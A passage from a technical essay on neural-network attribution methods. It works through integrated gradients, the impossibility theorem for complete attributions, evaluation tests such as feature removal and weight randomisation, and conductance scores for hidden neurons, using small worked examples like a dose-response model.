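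The distance also probably does not measure different reasoning. For example, the model F = x₁ + x₂ applies one rule to everybody. For a person with the values (2, 2), group averages of (0, 0) and (1, 0) give attributions of (2, 2) and (1, 2). Scaled to length 1, these become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.45, 0.89), so the penalty is positive although the model does not use group membership. In a linear model, the penalty mainly discourages the use of features whose averages differ between the groups. That may be sensible, since such features can stand in for group membership, but it is a different goal from consistent reasoning.

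The size of the improvement on COMPAS is uncertain because two experiments gave very different distances for the network without penalties. In one, the distance was 0.193 for the ordinary network and 0.034 with all the penalties. In the other, which removed parts of the method in turn, the distance was already 0.030 without any penalty, and fell to 0.028 with the explanation penalty alone and 0.023 with both penalties. Popoola and Sheppard do not explain the sixfold difference between the two distances without penalties.

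## What the axioms do not guarantee

Someone who reads a heatmap or penalises an attribution usually wants to know how the prediction would change if a feature changed. An attribution can satisfy every axiom without answering that question. Suppose a model predicts how many points a patient's symptoms will improve from the number of tablets x the patient takes each day:

f(x) = 10x up to x = 1, and 11 − x above it

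The predicted improvement is 9 for a patient who takes two tablets and 0 for one who takes none. The dose is the only feature, so by completeness its attribution from a baseline of 0 must be 9. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope, which is 10 over the first half of the line and −1 over the second, and multiplies the result, 4.5, by the change of 2. The attribution is correct, but a doctor who took it as a reason to raise the dose would harm the patient, since a third tablet lowers the predicted improvement to 8.

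The attribution of 9 is the difference between the output at two tablets and the output at the baseline. The doctor wants to know what happens if the dose changes from two, and that depends on the new dose. The output is 8 at three tablets, 10 at one and 0 at none. Only stopping the drug changes the output by the amount of the attribution, because it returns the dose to the baseline. With several features, even returning one of them to its baseline value need not change the output by that feature's attribution. For F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature ½, yet setting either one to zero lowers the output by 1.

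The gradient at two tablets is −1, which gives the right direction for small changes. But it is badly wrong for large changes, because extrapolating from it predicts an improvement of 11 for a patient who takes no tablets.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, describe a network for which the same distinction matters. It estimates the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. When the baseline is the average map for 1850–1880, the attributions highlight land and the mid-latitude oceans as the regions that made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period. When the baseline is the map for 2025, they explain why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler than 2025. Neither explanation shows how the estimate would change if one ocean warmed by a degree.

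### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions from complete and linear methods, such as IG and the Shapley value, can be no better than random guessing for inferring a model's behaviour. The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. A user might use the attributions to decide between two statements about the model near the input, such as "raising x raises the output" and "raising x lowers the output". Whatever rule the user applies, the class contains models on which it does no better than guessing. The result also applies to the search for spurious features and to algorithmic recourse, which is advice on what a person should change to get a different decision.

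The proof constructs models on which the rule fails. Four versions of the dose model illustrate the idea, all predicting an improvement of 9 at two tablets.

| Model up to x = 1 | Model above x = 1 | Output at x = 0 | Attribution | Effect of raising x from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 11 − x | 0 | 9 | Output falls |
| 4.5x | 4.5x | 0 | 9 | Output rises |
| 18 − 8x | 11 − x | 18 | −9 | Output falls |
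| 18 − 17x | 8x − 7 | 18 | −9 | Output rises |

Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 9 answers "rises" with probability q. The user is then right about the model 4.5x with probability q and about the original model with probability 1 − q. These probabilities sum to 1, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. The same holds for an attribution of −9.

The construction works because completeness makes the attribution depend on the output at the baseline, while the user is asking about outputs near the input. A flexible model can change one without the other. Two ReLUs are enough, since 10 × ReLU(x) − 11 × ReLU(x − 1) reproduces the original model for every dose. With more features, we can add up one such function per feature. Linearity lets us compute each function's attributions separately, so every feature can have any combination of attribution and local behaviour.

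Completeness and linearity, as Sundararajan and colleagues define them, are not quite enough for that last step. A rule could give x₁ its slope at the input and x₂ the rest of the total. This rule is complete and linear, and it reveals the slope in x₁ exactly. The dummy axiom excludes it, because the rule could give x₂ a nonzero attribution even when the model depends only on x₁. IG, expected gradients (EG) and the Shapley value all satisfy the dummy axiom, so the construction applies to all three.

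The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also covers EG, because they define IG with an average over a distribution of baselines, which is the EG formula. In the dose example, let the references be zero tablets and one tablet, equally often. The original model has an average reference output of 5, so EG gives the dose 9 − 5 = 4. The model that starts at 18 and falls to 10 is identical to the original above one tablet, but its average reference output is 14, so EG gives the dose 9 − 14 = −5.

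The attributions become informative if all the references lie close to the input. With a single reference of 1.9 tablets, the two models whose output falls both give −0.1, and the two whose output rises give 0.45 and 0.8. This is another argument for a reference that differs from the input only in the change the user is considering. The training set, EG's default source of references, rarely contains such examples when there are many features.

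The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that attributions are useless for a typical trained network. But the problem can arise without malicious design, for example in a model of a drug's effect, since many drugs help at low doses and harm at high ones. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, but they used IG only with single baselines, so those experiments do not test EG directly.

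### Replies to the theorem

One reply is to restrict the class of models. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could plausibly be. They prove that gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, nor are SHAP values about decision trees. They regard this as a rigorous rejection of the idea that any model can be explained, and they derive conditions under which several methods become informative.

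For example, without such a condition, a differentiable function with a slope of −1 at the input may start rising almost immediately as x increases. But if the slope never increases faster than 2 per unit of x, increasing x by δ changes the output by at most −δ + δ², so the output must fall for any increase smaller than 1.

For IG and EG, a practical restriction is monotonicity, meaning that the output only rises or only falls as a feature increases. The slopes in that feature then all have the same sign, and so does any nonzero IG attribution divided by the feature's change from the baseline. Of the four dose models, only 4.5x and the one that falls from 18 to 10 and keeps falling are monotone, and for both the sign of the attribution gives the right direction. A lender could reasonably train a credit model whose score never falls as income rises, but the restriction would be wrong for the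 drug because a monotone model can't represent an overdose.

Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend defining the task concretely and running the model repeatedly to answer it. They conclude that this simple approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. The doctor needs only two runs, which give an output of 9 at 2 tablets and 8.9 at 2.1. For a broader question, one can test changes drawn at random. If at least 5% of the changes a user might make would cause harm, 59 random draws have a 95% chance of including a harmful one.

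People usually want to know how a region of an image, such as a tumour or a traffic sign, affects a prediction, and seldom need to know what one pixel does. For a handful of regions, it is usually practical to replace each one and rerun the model, provided that somebody can say what the replacement should be. Doing this separately for each of an image's 150,528 features would take far longer than IG.

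Some tasks also conflict with other properties that users want. For example, an explanation that guides action cannot always be stable. Suppose a machine fails at settings strictly between −1 and 1, and an operator can move the setting by at most 1. The operator has to move up from 0.01 but down from −0.01, so an attribution that gives the right direction must flip between two almost identical inputs. If it changed smoothly, it would pass through zero somewhere between them and give no direction there.

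The third reply is to give up some of the axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity and add a continuity condition, which requires that when a sequence of models converges uniformly to a given model, their attributions converge to that model's attributions. The Riesz–Markov theorem then implies that any attribution meeting both conditions is a weighted sum (in general an integral) of the model's outputs at different inputs. Choosing an attribution method therefore means choosing these weights, which can be negative and can depend on the input being explained and on the feature.

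With the weights in their introductory example, a model with one feature gets its own output as the attribution. All four dose models would get 9, which doesn't show whether the output rises or falls as the dose increases. But a weight of 1 on the output at 2.1 tablets and −1 on the output at 1.9 gives −0.2 for the two models that fall and 0.9 and 1.6 for the two that rise. The framework can therefore express the right answer, but in practice the user first has to define the task by deciding which question to ask.

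IG does not meet the continuity condition. Adding the ripple 0.01 × sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) to any model of two features never changes the output by more than 0.01. But the ripple's slopes in x₁ and x₂ are 100 and −100 everywhere on the line from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the IG attributions at (1, 1) change by 100 and −100. Completeness still holds because the two changes cancel. The Shapley values, which use only the outputs at the four corners of the unit square, each change by about 0.003.

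Taimeskhanov and Garreau also consider choosing the weights by optimising an evaluation score, the share of a linear model's important features that the attribution correctly identifies. They acknowledge that the best weights generally differ from model to model, and that calculating them requires knowing which features are important, which is what people hope to learn from an attribution.

### Tests that remove features

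Because the axioms leave so much open, researchers also test attribution methods on trained networks, most often by removing the features with the highest attributions. The result depends on the value that replaces each removed feature, just as an attribution depends on its baseline. In the dose model, replacing two tablets with none lowers the output by 9, which agrees with IG, but replacing them with one tablet raises the output by 1. A test that fills in the baseline value therefore tends to favour methods that use the same baseline. Erion and colleagues reduced this problem by using several replacements in their 18 tests.

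*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* points out that a patch's shape and position can still influence a network after its pixels are replaced. If someone blacks out a stop sign along its edges, the image still contains a black octagon. Higgs and colleagues raise a similar problem for the atmosphere, where pressure, wind and temperature constrain one another. Changing one alone may produce a state that breaks the laws of physics, so they suggest changing physically coherent groups of variables together.

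Cui and Fan consider tests based on such marginal effects crude and sometimes wrong. They prefer to measure attribution error, the gap between an attribution and the quantity it is supposed to explain. But if that quantity is the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, every complete method has zero error.

A removal test is most convincing when several realistic replacements give the same result. If the output barely changes with all of them, the network probably did not need the removed features for that prediction. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, retrained the network after each removal. This avoids unfamiliar inputs, but the new network's accuracy shows only whether the removed pixels held information that was unavailable elsewhere. The original network may have relied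 on different pixels.

### Tests that randomise the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that changes the network's weights and keeps the input fixed. The weights store what the network has learned, so an explanation that is useful for debugging should change when they do. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, all together, layer by layer, or in a single layer, and compares the heatmaps from before and after. For the linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes with the weights as it should.

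A second version trains the same kind of network on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of these methods, reports that guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, produced heatmaps that were independent of the model's parameters and training data, even though their heatmaps had done well on other measures. This showed that an attractive heatmap can have little to do with what the network learned.

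IG passes the weight-randomisation test when heatmaps are compared by rank correlation, a common numerical measure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) randomised an Inception image classifier one layer at a time, starting from the last. The rank correlation between the original IG heatmaps and those from the randomised network fell close to zero once the last layer was random, and stayed there as the remaining layers were randomised. The other methods in the comparison that leave the gradients unmodified were also sensitive to the weights.

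Passing a weight-randomization test is weak evidence for an attribution method, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass easily. The choice of images can also make a method look worse than it is. With a black baseline, integrated gradients (IG) gives zero to every black pixel whatever the weights are, so for white digits on a black background, the heatmaps of a trained and a random network both show the outline of the digit.

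*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) confirms that the test's outcome depends on the data. It uses images that contain two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trains one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. On these images, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their heatmaps differed visibly from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation passed a version of the test it had failed before. A method may fail the test because the original task gives trained and random networks similar things to highlight. But guided backpropagation still violates Sensitivity(a), so its success on these images does not make its heatmaps trustworthy elsewhere.

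### Images with regions that cannot matter

Another approach is to build inputs for which part of the right answer is known. In the Grid Pointing Game, researchers arrange photographs of different classes in a grid and compute a heatmap to explain the network's high score for one class. The heatmap's score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of that class. In a grid of four, a heatmap that spreads its attribution evenly scores ¼, and a perfect one scores 1.

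The weakness of this game is that the whole grid can influence the score for a class. If two of the photographs show dogs of different breeds, features of one dog may raise the score for the other breed. An attribution method then loses points for correctly attributing the score to those features.

"Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations" removes the ambiguity with a setting called DiFull. It passes each of the four photographs in a grid through the network separately and gives each its own final classification step, so the other three cannot affect its score. The experiments used photographs that VGG19 or ResNet-152 had classified with at least 0.99 confidence, with 2,000 attributions per method in each setting. The top left and bottom right photographs belonged to the same class, which can reveal whether a method highlights every object of that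 class regardless of whether the network used it. In one example, Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer, highlighted a butterfly in the bottom right corner that had no connection to the score.

Every slope in a disconnected photograph is zero, so IG and EG give its pixels exactly zero, whatever the baseline. This result is known in advance because both methods satisfy the dummy axiom. DiFull is therefore good for detecting methods that violate the axiom, but it cannot rank those that satisfy it. It also doesn't show how credit should be divided among the pixels inside the connected photograph, which remains uncertain.

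The same experiments suggest that some published rankings compare methods under unequal conditions. Methods such as Grad-CAM usually explain only the last layers of a network, which is easier than explaining the prediction in terms of pixels. When the experiments applied every method at the same layer, the differences between some of them nearly disappeared. Smoothing the IG heatmaps also helped them locate the right photograph. A poor score for IG on such a test may therefore come from pixel-level noise rather than the choice of baseline or path.

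### A system with known equations

Higgs and colleagues wanted numerical references for the attributions themselves, so they used a system whose equations are known exactly. The Lorenz-63 system is a simplified model of a heated fluid with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system's state traces a butterfly-shaped path with two lobes, and small differences near the centre determine which lobe it enters next. A small network trained to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead explained 99.99% of the variation in new data.

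The equations determine the true slopes, which are exactly how the future state responds to a small change in the present one. Higgs and colleagues used these slopes to compute three references. The first is the slopes alone, to match the gradient. The second multiplies the slopes by the present state, to match gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The third applies the IG formula to the slopes, with the system's mean state as the baseline, to match IG and the Shapley value. They compared seven methods with each reference at 500 points.

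| Agreement with the references | Reference that matches the method | Reference for a different kind of method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attributions with the right sign | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Correlation between sizes | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The left column excludes one version of LRP, which passes back only positive contributions and agreed poorly even with its own reference. As the dose model illustrates, gradients and baseline attributions measure different things, and neither is a rough estimate of the other. The low correlations in the right column support this distinction.

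The high figures on the left are weaker evidence for the methods than they appear. Because the reference for IG uses IG's own formula, close agreement shows that the network has learned the right slopes along the line, but not that averaging slopes from the mean state is a good way to explain a forecast. Higgs and colleagues accept that each reference is a ground truth only for the methods it was built to match. They did not test EG, which would have compared each state with states the system actually visits. The system may never visit the mean state.

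Attributions agreed best with the physics in the unstable region between the lobes, even though the network's forecasts were better in the stable lobes. Errors grow slowly in the lobes, so a network can forecast well there even if its slopes are wrong. A hospital or a weather service therefore can't assume that an accurate prediction rests on the right relationships between inputs and outputs.

For working weather models, nobody knows the true equations exactly, but physical models provide approximate gradients for comparison. Higgs and colleagues report two such comparisons with different outcomes. For the storm Xynthia, the gradients of a neural network highlighted the same narrow band of moisture as a physical model did. For GraphCast, a neural weather model, another team found that the gradients overstated the effect of moisture tenfold and missed structure that physics predicts upstream.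 The team had computed the gradients exactly, so the fault lay in what the network had learned. IG or EG would add up the same faulty gradients and still satisfy completeness.

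## Carrying attribution from inputs to neurons

Input attributions do not show which parts of the network produced a prediction. For example, someone who finds that a weather model exaggerates the effect of moisture may want to know which neurons cause the error. Researchers have extended integrated gradients (IG) to hidden neurons for this purpose. But a neuron's "importance" can mean several things, and papers and software libraries use overlapping names for them.

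### Three scores that are easy to confuse

Consider a network with two inputs and a hidden layer of two neurons:

y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂

y₂ = x₁

F = 4y₂ − y₁

All these values are 0 at the baseline (0, 0). At the input (1, 1), the activations are 3 and 1, and the output is 1.

A neuron's importance for the output is its share of the change in the output. The activation of y₁ rises by 3 and has a weight of −1 in the output, so its share is −3. The share of y₂ is 4.

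**An input's importance for a neuron** measures how much the input contributes to the neuron's activation, rather than to the network's output. For y₁, x₁ receives 1 and x₂ receives 2.

The part of an input's importance that flows through a neuron depends on how the input affects the neuron and how the neuron affects the output. In this network, x₂ raises y₁ by 2, which lowers the output by 2, so −2 of x₂'s attribution flows through y₁. The table gives this score for each input-neuron pair.

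| | Through y₁ | Through y₂ | Sum (IG attribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| x₂ | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum (neuron's importance for the output) | −3 | 4 | 1 |

The inputs' importance for y₁ is (1, 2), but their contributions to the output through y₁ are (−1, −2). Using the first pair to explain the prediction would give the wrong signs, because x₂ strongly activates y₁, which lowers the output.

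This mistake is easy to make because similar names refer to different quantities. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) uses "Neuron Integrated Gradients" for a neuron's importance for the output. In Captum, according to its *Neuron Attribution* documentation page, the class NeuronIntegratedGradients computes an input's importance for a neuron, while NeuronConductance computes the part of the input's importance for the output that flows through the neuron. For y₁, the 2018 method gives −3 and Captum's NeuronIntegratedGradients gives (1, 2).

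### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced conductance in *How Important Is a Neuron?* to measure how much of an IG attribution flows through a neuron. The conductance of neuron y for input i is

Condᵢʸ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

where both slopes are those at the point x′ + α(x − x′). The IG formula has the slope of the output in the input at this place. Conductance has a product of two slopes instead, one from the input to the neuron and one from the neuron to the output. Adding up a neuron's conductances over all the inputs gives its total conductance, which measures its importance for the output.

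Completeness across a layer follows from the chain rule. The slope of the output with respect to input i is the sum of these products over all the neurons in the layer, so the conductances for input i add up to its IG attribution. The total conductances of the layer's neurons therefore add up to F(x) − F(x′).

This argument assumes that every route from the inputs to the output passes through the layer. Suppose y = x and F = y + x, so half of x's effect bypasses the neuron y. As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises by 2, but the conductance of y is only 1. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have such bypasses around every layer. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which carries the earlier values forward. The neurons of one layer then account for only part of the change in output, unless we count the bypass as another unit. Adding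 up conductance across several layers can count the same effect more than once.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compare conductance with three simpler scores. The first, the neuron's activation, is never negative for a ReLU, so it cannot show that a neuron lowers the output. The second, activation times gradient, fails under saturation, as input times gradient does. The third, internal influence, averages the slope ∂F/∂y along the line but ignores how the neuron's activation changes. For example, if y = −x and F = y, raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. The conductance of y is −1, which matches this change, but its internal influence is +1.

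The conductances for separate inputs can also suggest what a neuron does. In a network that rates the sentiment of reviews, Dhamdhere and colleagues found three filters (groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions) through which the phrase "not good" affected the score. Among about 4,000 other sentences, those with high conductance for these filters mostly contained negations or words that weaken a statement. The phrase "not bad" used a different set of filters. These results are reasonable evidence that the network has units for negation, though choosing examples by high conductance leaves out sentences in which the filters were active but had little effect.

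### Total conductance as a path method

The formula seems to require the slope of every neuron in every input, which takes a lot of computation. Shrikumar and colleagues removed this requirement with a short proof. It starts from the total conductance:

Condʸ(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

On the straight line, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate dxᵢ/dα at which input i moves. It is constant, so we can move it inside the integral. The slope ∂F/∂y is the same for every i, so we can take it out of the sum:

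Condʸ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × [Σᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ × dxᵢ/dα] dα

By the chain rule, the sum in brackets is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as the input moves along the line. Therefore

Condʸ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα

This is the formula for a path method, with neurons in place of inputs. The path is the series of activations the layer takes on as the input moves in a straight line. This path is usually curved, and some activations may rise and then fall.

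To compute the integral, one runs the network at n evenly spaced points on the line, multiplies the slope ∂F/∂y at each point by the change in activation since the previous point, and adds up the products. One backward pass per point gives the slopes for every neuron in the layer, so the computation takes about as long as ordinary IG.

### One network, four answers

A small network shows how much the path matters. It has one input x, which rises from 0 to 1, and two neurons:

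y₁ = x², y₂ = x, F = y₁ × y₂

The output is x³, so it rises from 0 to 1. The slope of F in y₁ is y₂, and the slope in y₂ is y₁. When x = α, y₁ changes at the rate 2α and y₂ at the rate 1, so the total conductances are

y₁: ∫₀¹ α × 2α dα = ⅔

y₂: ∫₀¹ α² × 1 dα = ⅓

They add up to 1, as completeness requires. With only 10 steps, the sum of products gives 0.715 and 0.385. These add up to 1.10, so the completeness check again shows that more steps are needed.

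A second approach treats the hidden layer as the input and moves both activations in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At position t, both slopes equal t, so each neuron receives ½. This also satisfies completeness, but the path passes through activations that the network cannot produce. For example, both neurons equal 0.5 at the midpoint, but in the network y₁ is 0.5 only when x is about 0.71, which makes y₂ about 0.71 too.

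One can also move each neuron separately while holding the other at its final value of 1. The slope is then 1 throughout, so each neuron receives a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, twice the change in the output, which violates completeness.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list three ways to apply IG inside a network. They consider the first, conductance, arguably the most principled, although recent benchmarks do not use it. The second, IG-inputs, also moves the input, but averages a neuron's slope along the line and multiplies the average by the neuron's total change. This is accurate for a neuron that changes at a steady rate, such as y₂. For y₁, which changes slowly at first and quickly at the end, it gives ½ instead of ⅔. The third, IG-activations, moves the activations directly.

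| Version | What moves | y₁ | y₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The input | ⅔ | ⅓ | 1 |
| IG-inputs | The input | ½ | ⅓ | ⅚ |
| Straight line in activation space | Both neurons together | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| IG-activations, as the formula defines it | One neuron at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |

(One of their formulas for conductance uses a constant rate for the neuron and is really IG-inputs, but the sum printed below it is correct. The sums for the other two versions lack a division by the number of steps, which does not affect the ranking of neurons.)

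The formula for IG-activations sets one neuron at a time, but two details suggest that Arora and colleagues' code moves many together. First, if only one neuron is set by hand, integrating the slope in that neuron gives exactly the change in output from resetting it to its baseline activation, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. One extra run of the network would give the same number without gradients. Second, they report that IG took 10 backward passes in their setup, but their language model has more than 14,000 neurons in each layer, and moving them separately would take 10 passes for each neuron. If the code moves a whole layer together, its scores correspond to the third row of the table, not the fourth, and they divide the change in output among the neurons instead of measuring the effect of resetting each one. Anyone who reuses such scores should check the code to see which of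 these they represent.

### How much the version matters in trained networks

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance by using it to choose filters in an ImageNet classifier. They took four sets of five labels, with about 30 images per label for choosing the filters and 20 for testing. They trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of only the chosen filters. Its average accuracy over the four sets depended on how they chose the filters.

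| Score used to choose the filters | 5 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 46.5% | 60.5% |

Conductance clearly outperforms the other methods when only a few filters are allowed. But the test measures whether a filter's activation helps identify the label, and a filter can do that even if the original network hardly uses it.

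Shrikumar and colleagues used a more direct test on a network that classifies handwritten digits. In each of two layers, they reset the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from baseline, and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance with 10 steps and 255.7 with 100 steps. Multiplying the gradient at the input by each neuron's difference from its baseline did equally well, with an error of 255.3. DeepLIFT, with its default settings, had an error of 145.7 and took 15 seconds for the whole test instead of 564.

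So the path hardly mattered on this network, and the more principled score did not predict the effect of resetting neurons any better. Completeness guarantees that the scores match the effect only when the whole layer is reset, and the test reset a tenth of it. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the plain gradient's good result, because the plain gradient fails under saturation.

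### Averaging over a reference distribution

Conductance takes its baseline from IG, so the choice of baseline affects the neurons' scores too. Expected gradients (EG) suggests the remedy of averaging over baselines drawn from a reference distribution D:

E[Condʸ(x)] = E[∂F/∂y × dy/dα]

As in EG, we can estimate this average by drawing a new baseline and position for each sample. If every path from input to output passes through a layer, the scores for that layer add up to F(x) − E[F(x′)].

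Each draw needs somewhat more computation than in EG because a neuron's rate of change varies along the line, whereas an input changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is known in advance. The neuron's rate can be computed from its activations at two nearby points, or with a forward-mode derivative, which carries the rates of change through the network along with the activations.

In the network F = x³, suppose the input is 1 and the reference is −1 or 1 with equal probability. With reference −1, the conductance is 4/3 for y₁ and 2/3 for y₂. With reference 1, both are 0 because the reference equals the input. The average conductances are therefore 2/3 and 1/3. Their sum is 1, which equals the output at the input (1) minus the average output at the references (0).

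Averaging the activations first would give different attributions. The mean activations over the two references are y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, a combination that no input can produce. Only y₂ changes along the straight line from (1, 0) to (1, 1), so y₂ receives the whole attribution of 1 and y₁ receives none.

Averaging over baselines is also different from averaging over the inputs to be explained. The latter shows which neurons matter for a task in general. Arora and colleagues average over pairs of sentences, each made up of an input and its baseline, such as "The parents" and "The parent". *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) averages total conductance over many queries and documents for three models that judge whether a document is relevant to a query. It also adds up each neuron's conductance over all the words of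 the text, because the network applies the same neuron at every word.

Averaging scores across datasets can hide large differences between them. Vast and colleagues compared the neurons and attention heads in the top 1% by average score with those in the top 1% for every dataset. On datasets from outside the training domain, almost no units in the two larger models were in the top 1% for all of them, so each dataset had largely its own set of important units. In the smallest model, the two groups were similar in size.

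### Why a neuron's score must depend on the implementation

Implementation invariance is reasonable for inputs, because two networks that compute the same function have the same inputs, but the networks may have different neurons. For example, x³ can also be computed as the product of three neurons that each equal x, and each of those neurons has a conductance of ⅓. That network has no neuron corresponding to y₁ = x², so there is no score to compare with that of y₁.

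Applying the axiom to neurons unchanged would make the scores useless. Swapping two neurons in an ordinary layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output the same for every input, so the axiom would require the score at each position to stay the same. But each position now holds the other neuron, so if a score belongs to the neuron and not to its position, the two neurons must have had equal scores. This applies to every pair, so all the neurons in the layer would get the same score, including any whose outgoing weights are zero.

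A weaker requirement does make sense. If two networks have a layer with the same activations for every input, and the layers above compute the same output from those activations, then the neurons in that layer should have the same scores, however the rest of each network carries out its computations. Conductance meets this requirement because it uses only the slopes of the function from inputs to activations and the function from activations to output. Shrikumar and colleagues say that their version of conductance inherits implementation invariance from IG, but this is correct only in the weaker sense.

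Even this leaves some unreasonable scores, as an example in *How Important Is a Neuron?* shows. Let y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ and F = y₁ × y₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Each neuron receives ½. If two neurons that both equal √x₂ replace y₂, and F becomes the product of all three neurons, neither y₁ nor the function from inputs to output changes. But DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation then give each neuron ⅓, because the three are interchangeable in the product, so the score of y₁ falls from ½ to ⅓. Following a straight line in activation space also gives each neuron ⅓. Conductance still gives ½ to y₁, and gives ¼ to each new neuron.

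A neuron's score should be able to change even when its activations and the network's function stay the same. Suppose two networks each contain neurons A and B, both equal to x. The first network outputs A and ignores B, while the second outputs B and ignores A. Both networks compute F = x, and A has the same activations in both, but its conductance is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. This is correct because the second network does not use A.

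### Which axioms still make sense

Most of the other axioms must be reinterpreted for neurons. In the table, g is the function that the layers above compute from the layer's activations.

| Axiom | Reading for neurons | Does conductance satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The layer's scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) | Yes, if nothing bypasses the layer |
| Dummy axiom | A neuron that g ignores receives zero | Yes |
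| Linearity | Scores for a weighted sum of two functions g are the weighted sum of the scores, with the layers below unchanged | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Scores depend only on g and on the layer's activations as functions of the input | Yes |
| Symmetry preservation | Neurons that are interchangeable in g and equal at both ends receive equal scores | Only if they are also equally important along the path |
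| Sensitivity(a) | If only one neuron's activation differs between baseline and input, and the outputs differ, it receives a nonzero score | Not always |

Dhamdhere and colleagues adopt the first three axioms and prove that any method satisfying them is a weighted average of path methods on the hidden layer. The proof covers only activations restricted to a finite grid of values. The path may depend on the layers below but not on g, so the three axioms don't determine whether to use the straight line or the curve that conductance follows.

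To choose between them, they add an axiom called partition consistency. If we can divide the neurons into groups that each depend only on a separate group of inputs, each group of neurons should receive the same total attribution as its inputs. For example, let y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₂ and F = √y₁ × y₂, which equals x₁x₂ for non-negative inputs. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG gives each input ½, so each neuron should also receive ½. Integrating along a straight line in activation space instead gives ⅓ to y₁ and ⅔ to y₂. (The paper prints ⅔ for y₁ because it omits a factor of ½, but the contradiction remains.) Conductance gives ½ to each. Squaring the activation changes the slope ∂F/∂y and the rate dy/dα by factors that cancel, so the score does not depend on the scale of a neuron's activation.

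This is a good argument against the straight line for anyone who wants neuron scores to agree with input attributions, but it does not make conductance the only possible method. Partition consistency applies only when the groups exist, and in most trained networks nearly every neuron depends on nearly every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that a uniqueness proof would need another axiom.

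Symmetry preservation seems less appropriate for neurons than for inputs, because whether two neurons deserve equal credit depends on how the layers below drive them as well as on how the layers above use them. In the network F = x³, y₁ and y₂ are interchangeable in the product and have equal values at both ends of the path, so the axiom would give them ½ each. Conductance gives them ⅔ and ⅓ because y₁ is smaller than y₂ between the endpoints.

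The failure of Sensitivity(a) is a more serious limitation. In the same network, let x move from −1 to 1. The activation of y₁ is 1 at both ends, and only y₂ differs. But y₁ falls to 0 and rises again on the way, so its conductance is 4/3 out of a total change of 2. On a path with a longer detour, like the one where path methods failed for inputs, the only neuron that changed can receive zero conductance. Resetting y₁ to its baseline activation would have no effect, since it already has that value. Conductance therefore describes how a neuron took part in the change along the line from baseline to input. Finding the effect of resetting a neuron requires resetting it and running the network again.

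## Comparing attribution scores with neuron-level analyses

Besides computing a neuron's attribution score, researchers can look for inputs that activate the neuron and write a label for what those inputs share. They can use probing, which means training a small classifier to predict some fact from the activations of the neuron's layer. They can also ablate the neuron, which means replacing its activation with a fixed value, and see what changes. Attribution is faster because a few backward passes score every neuron at once, so it would be useful to know how well the scores agree with these other analyses.

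### What agreement can show

Two attribution methods can be compared by their lists of top neurons. Pythia-1b, a small language model, has 131,072 neurons (16 layers of 8,192), so two random lists of 50 would share only 0.02 neurons on average. A large overlap therefore shows that the scores are not noise, but it does not show that they are right, because most of these methods multiply a gradient by an activation, and a misleading gradient can cause the same error in both. A small overlap may be harmless. If five neurons account for nearly all of an effect, two methods can agree on those five, order the rest at random and still be equally useful.

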